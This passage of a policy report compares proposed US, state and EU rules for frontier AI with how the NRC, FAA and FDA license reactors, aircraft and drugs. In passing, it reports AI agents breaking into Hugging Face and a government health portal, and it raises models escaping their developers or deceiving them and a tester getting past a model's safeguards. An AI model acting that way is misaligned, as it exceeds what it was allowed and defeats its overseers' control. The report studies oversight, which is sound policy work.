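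| Anthropic's framework | A company's proposal | An independent evaluator engaged by the developer | An agency, directly or through a court, after certain violations |

The EU has the strongest powers now in force. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, test a model, require the developer to reduce a serious risk and, if necessary, take the model off the European market. But it has to learn of the danger in time, and a model released first in America can do harm before the Commission has the authority to act.

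Amodei wants the American government to treat frontier models like aircraft. Companies would have to have a qualified third party test them, and the government could block or reverse a release if a model fell short. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) contrasted this with a plan OpenAI had published eight days earlier, in which the evaluator could not block a release.

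Anthropic's framework is more cautious than the essay. It presents the power to block as a range of options and suggests that policymakers might start with a lighter version. In the most detailed option, the agency could act only on one of four violations:

- The developer has not published its reports or completed the outside evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
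- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's own assessment, or the evaluator's, found that its models "as deployed" pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

The agency could then fine the developer, forbid it to release more models until it corrected the violation or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. As worded, the last violation can occur only after a release, whereas the Federal Aviation Administration certifies an airliner before it carries passengers. An optional provision in the framework would bar the agency from relying on its own view of the risk. That would protect companies from a hostile official, but it would also prevent officials from acting on a danger they had found and the evaluator had missed.

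Requiring approval before release would prevent more harm than a power to withdraw models, but it would also delay safe models. Withdrawal doesn't work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the regulator can't retrieve the copies. The case for prior approval is therefore stronger for downloadable models than for hosted ones, but none of these designs distinguishes between the two.

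### Monitoring and incident reports

A developer can change a model after launch, and users find uses for it that testers missed. Anthropic's framework would require developers to publish a risk report every six months. The FRONTIER Act would have large developers send the Under Secretary a confidential summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Internal use matters because a model may help build its successor, or escape from its developer's computers, before the company sells it.

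The November proposal for a hazard scale would go further and station examiners inside the companies, as bank and nuclear regulators do. Pentagon staff already oversee work in contractors' factories as it happens. On-site examiners would see problems that a company might leave out of a report, but they might come to share the outlook of the people they work beside or hope for a job at the company.

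Deadlines for reporting incidents vary. SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*. New York will allow 72 hours. The FRONTIER Act also sets 72 hours, and 24 hours for telling law enforcement about an incident that threatens imminent death or serious injury. Anthropic's framework proposes 15 days, which is too slow for an incident such as the theft of a model.

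The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the deadline for reporting it. The FRONTIER Act counts any loss of control over a frontier model, but Anthropic's framework counts it only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Under Anthropic's definition, a developer might not have to report such a break-in unless the model had also deceived the developer. The FRONTIER Act does not define "loss of control", so it could also lead to disputes over what must be reported. Kelley reported that Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models because of the Hugging Face incident.

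Europe already has this difficulty. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, and defines these mainly by their consequences, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. The Institute for Law & AI, in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared code, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about its agent's breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The institute thinks uncertainty about which incidents must be reported may be part of the reason.

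Employees are another source of information. The Great American AI Act draft protected whistleblowers across the industry, but the FRONTIER Act dropped that entire title. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a blog post, points out that the bill lets any member of the public report an incident confidentially, so an employee could use the channel but might lose their job for it. Anthropic's framework and SB 53 both include whistleblower protection. Restoring that protection would be an easy improvement to the federal bill.

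### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act gives its strongest power to the Commerce Secretary, who may suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but does not need that official's agreement.

The procedure has two stages. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination, and the Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first. If the danger is too urgent for that, the Secretary must explain why in writing. The order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and issue a decision within 30 days of the request. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making new findings. Every order must state the conditions for lifting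 it, and Congress gets a copy within three days.

This is much more than Anthropic got in June. But a company would be worse off in one respect, because no court could review a provisional order, except on constitutional grounds, until the Secretary had issued a final one. The June controls lasted 18 days, so under this bill a judge might never have considered them. The hearing is a weak substitute, because the Secretary who issued the order also appoints the hearing officer. The bill could be amended to let a judge suspend a provisional order that had no evidence behind it, without slowing the process much.

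The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That seems to rule out another letter like the one in June, but Commerce could say it was acting for a different reason. In June, it cited the danger that foreign military-intelligence services would get the models, and a court would have to decide whether that counts as an imminent catastrophic risk.

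The trigger is also vague. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. The Secretary must apply any relevant published test methods but does not have to publish any. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* makes the same criticism of several proposals, including recommendations that California released on November 18, and also calls for testing the shutdown procedure before it is needed.

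Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a rival plan. The bill from Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would require companies to be able to shut down their models and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies. This capability would be useful under any of these designs, because an order to stop a model has little effect if the developer can't carry it out.

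### Penalties and appeals

SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, and New York's law allows the same for a first violation. For a company with $20 billion in annual sales, that is about half an hour's revenue. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, which for the same company would be $600 million. Anthropic also wants penalties that rise with revenue and with repeated violations. The FRONTIER Act ordinarily caps fines at $1 million per violation but counts each day as a separate violation, so a developer that stayed in violation for a year could owe $365 million. Violating an emergency order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

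The FRONTIER Act divides these powers among several officials. The Under Secretary can demand information, order extra assessments and license verifiers, but cannot fine a developer or stop a release. The Secretary can stop a release. Only the Attorney General, or a state attorney general who has opted in, can sue for a fine. This division protects companies from a single overbearing agency, but the president can dismiss all the federal officials involved. The states are only a partial check, because a federal lawsuit would pause a state's lawsuit over the same violation. A friendly Attorney General could therefore shield a favored company by suing it and proceeding slowly.

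The Under Secretary's office is weak in other ways. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that the bill establishes the office in one line of the definitions, which says only that the Secretary appoints the Under Secretary. By comparison, Sunstein's proposed commission would have five members and could impose fines itself.

A developer could challenge a final emergency order in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a schedule within ten days. The order would stay in force unless the judge suspended it, and the judge could overturn it only if it was unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. Under one option in Anthropic's framework, the agency would instead have to sue before imposing any remedy, although in an emergency it might act first and have its order reversed if a court did not uphold it in time. This option protects better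 against favoritism because a judge would hear the evidence in every case, even when a small company could not afford to sue.

### A model that fails a cyber test

Imagine a very large developer plans to release a model called Kestrel on March 15. On March 1, an outside tester gets past Kestrel's safeguards and has it try to break into a simulated company network without human help. Kestrel succeeds in six of ten attempts. In its published safety plan, the developer said it would not release a model that succeeds more than three times. Engineers think they can fix the safeguards in a month, but a rival is about to launch.

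Under California's law, the developer has to follow its own plan, so releasing Kestrel on March 15 would be a violation. The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million, which is small compared with a month of lost sales. The company could also change the plan. If it raised the limit to seven on March 10, it would have until April 9 to publish its reasons, and by then Kestrel would have been on sale for more than three weeks. The company would have to summarize its risk assessment in its report on the model, so customers and journalists could find out about the failed test, and that embarrassment might well deter the company more than the fine would.

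If the licensed verifier learned of the result and concluded on March 1 that its earlier approval no longer held, the FRONTIER Act would require it to tell the Under Secretary and the developer by March 8. The developer would then have a week, until launch day, to describe its planned fix, and the verifier would have another week to say whether the fix was good enough. This exchange would not stop the launch. The bill requires the developer to answer the verifier's recommendations but not to follow them, though the Under Secretary's rules could add that duty.

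If the verifier thought a catastrophe was imminent, it would have to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary by March 4. The Secretary could suspend the release after giving the developer a chance to fix the fault, and an order issued on March 6 could last until April 20. But six successes in a simulation do not show that real attackers would do $1 billion in damage. The verifier might hesitate to report an imminent catastrophe when the developer is a paying client, and a Secretary who disliked the company might be less careful.

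Under Anthropic's framework, the developer would have to publish the test results when it released Kestrel. If its own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards on, the agency could act against the company after the release, seeking a fine and a ban on further models or, in an extreme case, restrictions on Kestrel itself. The threat to its next model would probably persuade the company to delay the release by a month. If Congress followed Amodei's comparison with aircraft more closely, the company could not release Kestrel until it passed the tests.

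A narrower rule would handle this case better than any of the three designs. If a model failed a test in the developer's own safety plan, the developer could not release the model or loosen the plan until an evaluator confirmed the fix. Kestrel would be released about a month late, and models that passed their tests would not be delayed. The rule would give developers a reason to write easier tests into their plans, so it would work only if the regulator also set a minimum standard for the tests.

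## How regulators approve reactors, aircraft and medicines

Like Amodei, Khanna draws on older industries, mentioning nuclear power and aviation, and opponents of licensing warn of an "FDA for AI". A company needs permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before it can run a reactor, from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before it can carry passengers in a new type of airliner, and from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell a new medicine. Companies do nearly all the testing, and these federal agencies decide what evidence to demand and whether to believe it.

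| | NRC | FAA | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the applicant submits | A safety analysis and an environmental report | Drawings, analyses and test results for each safety rule | Results of laboratory work and human trials |
| Who tests | The applicant, with checks by NRC staff | The manufacturer, with checks by FAA staff and by its own delegated employees | The company, with FDA staff reanalyzing the data |
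| Who decides | Up to five commissioners, by vote | FAA officials | FDA officials, usually career scientists |
| How long it takes | 14 to 22 months for the construction permits of 2026 | Five to nine years for a new type | About 8 or 12 months, after years of trials |
| Who pays the agency | Industry, for 84% of the budget | Mostly passengers and taxpayers | Industry, for about two-thirds of the drug program |
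| After approval | Inspectors at the plant | Mandatory repairs, or grounding | Reports of side effects, new warnings, withdrawal |

Of the three agencies, only the NRC is a multi-member commission whose statute protects its members from removal. Presidents have been free to dismiss the heads of the FAA and the FDA, so two of the country's best-known regulators built their reputations without that protection. The NRC's protection did not stop Trump from dismissing commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025 without giving a cause.

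### The conflict between promoting and regulating nuclear power

The 1954 law that made commercial nuclear power possible required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage the industry and to regulate its safety. The AEC also made the country's nuclear weapons, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) page *Governing Legislation*. During the 1960s, a growing number of critics charged that the AEC's rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant location were too lax, according to NRC's *Our History*. Officials who wanted reactors built had a reason to avoid rules that would slow construction, so the public had a reason to doubt them when they called a plant safe.

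By 1974, supporters of nuclear power wanted to separate its regulation from its promotion as much as its opponents did. On October 11 of that year, President Ford signed the law that broke up the AEC (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The NRC took over regulation, and the promotional work went to an agency that became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

Japan kept the regulation and promotion of nuclear power together much longer. Its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which did both. In March 2011, a tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. A parliamentary commission called the disaster man-made. It found that the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could black out the plant, and that the regulators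 had not made TEPCO prepare for one.

In September 2012, Japan replaced its nuclear safety agency with a five-member Nuclear Regulation Authority attached to the Environment Ministry. The new authority made operators show that each reactor met stricter rules before restarting it, which took years. In November 2024 it formally refused a restart for the first time, for a reactor at Tsuruga, because it could not rule out an active fault beneath it.

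The new regulator is stricter, but strictness can also do harm. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi studied the effects of leaving Japan's reactors idle after the accident. Electricity prices rose, people used less heating, and the economists estimate that the extra deaths in cold weather outnumbered the deaths from the accident.

### How the NRC licenses a reactor

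A company usually starts talking to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) long before it applies. TerraPower held more than 60 meetings with NRC staff about its planned reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming. The NRC also approved 15 "topical reports" from the company, each dealing with a technical subject separately from the main application, according to *Advanced Reactor Landscape* (Wilson, 2026).

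In the application, the company sets out what could fail, how the plant would respond and how much radiation could escape. NRC staff check the company's calculations, sometimes with their own computer models. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that Congress established, gives a separate opinion. The commissioners then hold a hearing and vote. Under the two-step process that TerraPower chose, the company needs a construction permit to build the plant and a separate license to operate it.

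The NRC accepted TerraPower's application in May 2024 and planned to finish the safety evaluation in August 2026. Its staff finished on December 1, 2025, and the commissioners took another three months to approve the construction permit, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *The NRC Issues Construction Permit for Terrapower’s Natrium Reactor*. The Department of Energy's *NRC Issues Construction Permit for TerraPower’s Natrium Advanced Reactor* reports that the staff's review came in 11% under budget. The approval, which the NRC (2026) announced in March, was the first for a commercial reactor in nearly a decade.

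Applicants pay the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) by the hour for the time its staff spend on reviews. In June, the NRC (2026) set the rate at $337, or $154 for advanced reactors. A 50,000-hour review would cost the developer of an advanced reactor $7.7 million. By law, the NRC must recover nearly all of its budget from the industry, apart from certain excluded activities. According to the NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), that meant $818.8 million of a $971.5 million budget. More than three-quarters of the fees are annual charges on companies that already hold licenses.

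Preparing the evidence can cost far more than the review. NuScale, the first company to have a small modular reactor design certified in the United States, says it spent more than $500 million on its application.

Once a plant is running, NRC inspectors work on the site, and the agency can order repairs or a shutdown. It does not always use this power promptly. In 2001, its staff suspected cracks in the reactor lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of the year, but then let it run until February 2002. After the shutdown, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole almost through the lid. The NRC's inspector general concluded that officials had delayed largely to spare the owner the cost of an earlier shutdown.

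The accident that most changed the system happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. A valve stuck open, operators misunderstood their instruments and reduced the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor's core melted. The plant released little dangerous radiation. Until then, regulators had worried mainly about large failures, such as a big pipe suddenly breaking. Afterward, the NRC paid much more attention to operator training, emergency planning and small faults that could combine into a severe accident.

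No member of the public is known to have been killed by radiation from an American commercial reactor. The NRC deserves only some of the credit. Strong containment buildings, which the AEC had already required, limited the harm at Three Mile Island. Plant owners also began to inspect one another after the accident, and an idle reactor costs its owner a great deal of money. Catherine Hausman found in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) that safety did not get worse, and on some measures may have improved, when plants moved from regulated utilities to companies selling power in competitive markets. The NRC oversaw both kinds of plant, so her finding suggests that owners' incentives also matter.

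### Whether the NRC stopped new reactors

Trump blamed the NRC for the nuclear industry's decline in a May 2025 executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). He noted that between 1954 and 1978 the government authorized 133 reactors that companies later completed. Only two of the reactors the NRC has authorized since then have entered commercial operation. He accused the agency of guarding against remote risks whatever the consequences, and of charging by the hour while "prolonged timelines" maximized its fees.

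Charging applicants by the hour gives the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission little financial reason to prolong reviews. Congress sets the agency's budget, and the agency uses annual fees to collect whatever the hourly fees do not cover. A slow review costs the applicant more but does not increase the agency's total income.

American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only four in 1975, the year the NRC opened and four years before the Three Mile Island accident. This timing also doesn't fit well with the charge that the NRC caused the decline. Utilities had ordered plants expecting electricity use to keep growing by about 7% a year. After the 1973 oil crisis it grew much more slowly, and high interest rates made large projects more expensive.

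The best evidence against the charge is what companies did with their licenses. Between 2012 and 2018, the NRC licensed 14 large reactors. Companies completed two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, and abandoned two in South Carolina after spending about $9 billion. Nobody built the other ten, mainly because natural gas was cheap and demand for electricity was flat. The NRC took about four years to review the Vogtle application. Construction took another eleven or twelve years, and the cost rose from about $14 billion to more than $30 billion.

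Regulation made reactors more expensive to build. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required changes to plants that were already half built, and crews had to redo finished work. But *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues, 2020) found that "soft" costs such as supervising workers caused more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. Safety rules explained only part of the later rise in the cost of containment buildings. Some of the supervision was needed to satisfy the NRC, so regulation's exact share of the increase is hard to measure.

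Trump's charge is more convincing for reactors that nobody applied to build. A start-up that expects to spend hundreds of millions of dollars before it gets an answer may never apply, and a count of approvals and refusals would not include its reactor.

### Faster reviews since 2024

Congress had already acted on this complaint. The ADVANCE Act, which became law in July 2024, cut the hourly rate for advanced reactors and directed the NRC to regulate in a way that "does not unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy. By the end of November 2025, the agency had completed 30 of the 36 tasks it was tracking under the act, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a think tank that supports advanced reactors.

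Trump's order goes further, calling for the NRC to decide on any new reactor within 18 months, enforce that deadline with fee caps, and rewrite its rules. By September 2026, the rewrite covered 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents. The fee caps took effect in August, but the NRC has left the binding deadlines to a later rule.

The NRC has nevertheless become much quicker. It approved construction of a small reactor at the Tennessee Valley Authority's Clinch River site in 14 months, four months ahead of schedule, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor* (2026). In November it approved construction of four reactors at a Dow chemical site in Texas on an 18-month schedule. The NRC (2026) counted this as its third construction permit for an advanced reactor that year.

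It is uncertain how much of this is due to the order. TerraPower had a draft of the NRC's safety evaluation in March 2025, two months before Trump signed the order. The chief executive of X-energy, which designed the reactors for Dow, credited the NRC's staff and six years of reforms by Congress, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026). The order is more likely to have contributed to the Clinch River result, since that review began in July 2025, after the signing. All three projects still need operating licenses, and Dow has not yet decided whether to build.

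It is too early to know how the changes will affect safety. The NRC wants to drop a 50-year-old rule that plants must keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", even when it is already below the legal limit. McDermott (2026) reports in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* that the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, says the limits will stay the same and the bar is no lower. But the proposal would also let plants average workers' doses over several years and, in some circumstances, request higher limits for the public, according to a letter released by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026).

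A new rule also limits reviews by the NRC's expert advisory committee to novel or safety-significant questions, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). This may use the experts' time well, but fewer people outside the agency's staff will be able to catch a mistake in a design that looks familiar.

Some of the reforms also partly revive the old conflict between promoting nuclear power and regulating it. In the fall of 2026, the NRC issued a rule that lets applicants rely on safety approvals from the Department of Energy or the military. This avoids repeating work, but the Department of Energy inherited the AEC's job of promoting nuclear power, and Trump has ordered the NRC not to revisit risks that the department has already addressed.

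### How the FAA certifies an aircraft

The FAA's main approval is the type certificate, which covers an aircraft's design. A manufacturer applying for one agrees with the FAA on which safety rules apply and how it will show that the design meets each one. If the aircraft has a feature that the rules don't cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it.

The manufacturer then runs the tests. It loads the wings to one and a half times the greatest force expected in service. For a large airliner, it normally has to show that everyone in a full cabin can get out within 90 seconds using half the exits. FAA pilots also fly the aircraft. For systems such as flight controls, engineers have to show that no single failure could cause a catastrophe, and that any combination of failures that could cause one is extremely improbable, which usually means less than one chance in a billion per hour of flight.

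The company also needs a production certificate for its factory, and every finished aircraft needs its own certificate of airworthiness. The FAA does not normally charge American manufacturers for certification, though they pay for their own tests. Its money comes mostly from taxes on tickets and fuel and from the general budget.

If a fault appears later, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, which makes owners inspect or repair every aircraft of that type. In an emergency, it can ground them all.

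The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every drawing, so it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer's employees, who act for the FAA when they approve a design. The FAA used to appoint these people individually. Under a system it created in 2005, a large manufacturer can choose them itself and manage them as a unit. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office supervising it had about 45 staff. In 2019, the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that doing all the delegated work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

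The argument for delegation is that Boeing's engineers know the aircraft better than any outsider. But delegation is risky because the engineers' careers depend on managers who also want the aircraft finished on time.

### The 737 MAX crashes and the 2020 reform

In 2012, Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX as an amended version of an aircraft first approved in 1967. This allowed some unchanged parts to meet older rules. Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the cost of retraining pilots in simulators. The MAX had larger engines, which tended to push its nose up in certain maneuvers. Boeing added software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor, to push the nose back down.

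Boeing could rely on a single sensor only because it did not class a false activation of MCAS as catastrophic. It assumed that pilots would recognize and correct the problem within seconds. In 2012, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. In 2016, Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful, and key FAA officials did not learn of the change. By then the FAA had delegated most of the MAX certification work to Boeing's staff.

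A false sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia in October 2018, and all 189 people on board died. FAA analysts then estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency issued a warning to pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed for the same reason and killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after most other countries had done so, and kept it on the ground for 20 months.

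Delegation was only part of the cause. Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that two of its employees had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Government engineers might also have missed the danger given the same incomplete information. But the FAA had made itself too dependent on Boeing to notice what was missing, and the FAA itself decided to let the plane keep flying after the first crash.

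The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without the pilot's command. The FAA approves the people who act on its behalf inside companies, and it must review critical design features itself before delegating further work on them. Managers who put undue pressure on these employees can face fines.

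The reform kept delegation but made it stricter, and approvals have become slower. Boeing's 777X first flew in January 2020 and was still uncertified at the end of 2025. The new rules also did little about manufacturing. A type certificate shows that a design is safe but not that the factory followed it. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled four bolts.

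### The separate accident investigator

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), not the FAA, leads the investigation of major accidents. An agency that approved the aircraft or runs the control tower has an obvious reason to blame the pilot. Congress set up the NTSB in 1967 and separated it completely from the Department of Transportation in 1975.

The National Transportation Safety Board can collect wreckage and demand records, but it can't make rules or fine anyone. It publishes the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, and the government must respond to its aviation recommendations within 90 days. Lawyers can't use its findings on cause as evidence in a suit for damages, so its staff can concentrate on preventing future crashes rather than on who owes damages.

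This independence has produced findings that the FAA might not have made about itself. In September 2019, the NTSB reported that the MAX's safety assessment relied on unrealistic assumptions about how pilots would react when several alarms went off at once. After an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the board found more than 15,000 cases since 2021 in which helicopters and airliners there had come too close. The FAA already had the data but had not acted on it.

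The NTSB's statute limits the president's power to remove its five members, but Trump dismissed its vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025. Because the board investigates and makes no rules, it is closer than most agencies to the kind of body whose members the Supreme Court might still allow Congress to protect from removal.

Congress also once required the FAA to both promote and regulate aviation. It removed most of the promotional duty in 1996, after a ValuJet crash in Florida killed 110 people. The MAX case suggests that removing such a duty is not enough to make a regulator independent of the industry.

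Flying has become much safer. Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reig Torra (2024) calculated that one passenger died for every 13.7 million boardings worldwide between 2018 and 2022, compared with one for every 350,000 between 1968 and 1977. Better engines, navigation and weather forecasts explain much of this, as does airlines' sharing of data on near misses. The death rate in the countries with the worst records was about 36 times that in the safest group, although airlines everywhere fly many of the same Boeing and Airbus models. Design certification therefore can't explain the difference. Training, maintenance, air traffic control and the supervision of airlines probably explain much more, and regulators play a part in all of these.

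### How the FDA approves a medicine

A company first tests a new drug in the laboratory and on animals, then sends the results to the FDA with a plan for human trials. If the FDA does not object within 30 days, the trials can begin. The table gives the FDA's rough figures for the three phases of human trials.

| Phase | Participants | Main purpose | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
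| 1 | 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers | Find a safe dose | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | See whether the drug seems to work, and look for side effects | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | Confirm that it works, often against a placebo or an existing treatment | About 25–30% |

The company pays for the trials and usually hires doctors and contractors to run them. Because it has a strong interest in the result, the FDA doesn't rely on its summary alone. Reviewers receive data on individual patients and redo the important calculations, while inspectors visit trial sites and factories. When a drug is hard to judge, the agency may ask a committee of outside experts to vote, but it can overrule them.

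Leonard Sacks and colleagues (2014) studied 302 applications for new drugs submitted to the FDA between 2000 and 2012. The FDA approved half of them the first time and almost three-quarters in the end. Common reasons for refusal were uncertainty about the right dose and trials that measured the wrong outcome.

Until the early 1990s, the FDA often took more than two years to review a new drug, partly because it had too few reviewers. In 1992, Congress let it charge companies fees in exchange for meeting deadlines. After a 60-day initial check, the FDA now aims to decide on 90% of standard applications for new drugs within ten months and 90% of priority applications within six. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million. This is small compared with the median cost of developing an approved drug, which Olivier Wouters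 and colleagues (2020) estimated at $985 million, including the cost of failures.

The fees have made the FDA faster, but it now depends on the companies it regulates for much of its money. Congress renews the system every five years, after the FDA and the industry have negotiated the deadlines and other goals. A company pays the same fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so it can't buy an approval. In 2025, the FDA began to promise decisions within one or two months for selected drugs that serve "national priorities". Officials have much more discretion over which drugs get these faster decisions than over the ordinary deadlines.

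After approval, doctors and companies report side effects, and the FDA can require new studies or warnings, or have the drug taken off the market. This stage is essential because a trial of 3,000 people will probably miss a side effect that kills one patient in 10,000.

The thalidomide disaster shaped today's FDA, although most of the harm occurred in other countries. In 1960, an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. At the time, a drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, found the safety evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the 60-day period. In late 1961, doctors linked the drug to severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but only 17 in the United States by the FDA's count, including some whose mothers had obtained the drug abroad.

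Congress responded in 1962 by requiring the FDA's explicit approval for every new drug and "substantial evidence" that it works. Kelsey had stopped thalidomide on safety grounds under the old law, so the requirement to prove effectiveness went well beyond the problem that prompted it.

Thalidomide is unusually clear evidence of what a regulator can achieve by withholding approval, because the same drug was on sale at the time in countries that had allowed it. For most medicines, the FDA's effect is harder to separate from the effects of doctors, lawsuits and companies' concern for their reputations.

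### Approving a harmful product and delaying a good one

An agency that approves products can err by approving something harmful or by refusing or delaying something good. Requiring more evidence makes the first error less likely but keeps every good product off the market for longer.

A regulator that is better at catching harm after approval needs less proof beforehand. Suppose a new heart drug would save 100 lives a month, but has a one-in-ten chance of a hidden fault that would make it kill 300 patients a month instead, until doctors notice after two years. Another year of trials would reveal the fault. Waiting would lead to an expected 0.9 × 100 × 12 = 1,080 deaths, while approving the drug now would lead to an expected 0.1 × 300 × 24 = 720, so the agency should approve it. But if doctors would need four years to notice the fault, approving the drug now would lead to an expected 1,440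 deaths, and the agency should wait.

Officials have personal reasons to prefer delay. If an approved drug kills people, the victims' families may testify before Congress. People who die because a good drug arrived late seldom know that it could have saved them. AIDS activists were an exception in 1988, when they surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs.

Some approvals have caused well-documented harm. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues (2005) estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The FDA had spent more than a year negotiating with Merck over a stronger warning that the agency had no power to impose. Congress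 gave the agency that power in 2007.

Disasters on this scale are rare. Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 new drugs and biological treatments that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. About a third later had a significant safety problem, which usually led to a new warning, but companies withdrew only three for safety reasons.

Deadlines may increase the risk of approving unsafe drugs, since a reviewer who is short of time might approve a doubtful drug to meet the target. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were several times more likely to have serious safety problems later, though FDA officials disputed some of the data. Even so, the faster reviews have probably prevented more deaths than they caused. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the 1992 law saved 140,000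 to 310,000 years of life by bringing good drugs to patients sooner. The loss was about 56,000 years even if the law is blamed for all the harm from drugs that were later withdrawn.

The harm from drugs that never appear is harder to measure. Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, tried to measure it in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), which is still the best-known criticism of the FDA. Companies introduced more than 40 new drugs a year in the years before the 1962 law and about 16 a year afterward. Peltzman used the earlier figures to predict that, without the law, the number would have stayed roughly the same. He therefore blamed the law for nearly all of the decline.

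Peltzman then asked whether the drugs that did appear were better. He reasoned that if companies had often sold useless drugs before 1962, doctors would have found out and stopped prescribing them. Sales of the older drugs should then have fallen more after their first years on the market than sales of the newer ones. He found little difference. He concluded that the law saved patients very little money on useless drugs and deprived them of many good ones. He estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on all their drug purchases.

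In a critical comment published in 1975, Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins argued that sales are a doubtful measure of whether a drug works. Controlled trials are needed because patients often recover on their own or feel better after taking a placebo, so a doctor may prescribe a useless drug for years without noticing.

Experts who reviewed the old drugs directly got a very different result from Peltzman's. The 1962 law required the FDA to check whether drugs it had approved since 1938 on safety alone were also effective, and the FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the evidence. By 1984, the FDA had dealt with 3,443 products and found 1,051, almost a third, ineffective.

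The law also can't explain the whole decline in new drugs. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which was slower to demand proof of effectiveness. Over the 1960s, new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. Scientists may have been running out of easy discoveries, and thalidomide had made companies everywhere more careful. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas still concluded that regulation had roughly doubled the cost of developing a new drug in the United States.

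Peltzman was therefore probably right that requiring proof of effectiveness kept some good drugs off the market, but he overstated how many and underestimated the number of useless drugs patients had been buying. His study also offers little evidence about the FDA's older power to refuse unsafe drugs, the power that kept thalidomide out.

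## Which existing methods of regulation suit frontier AI

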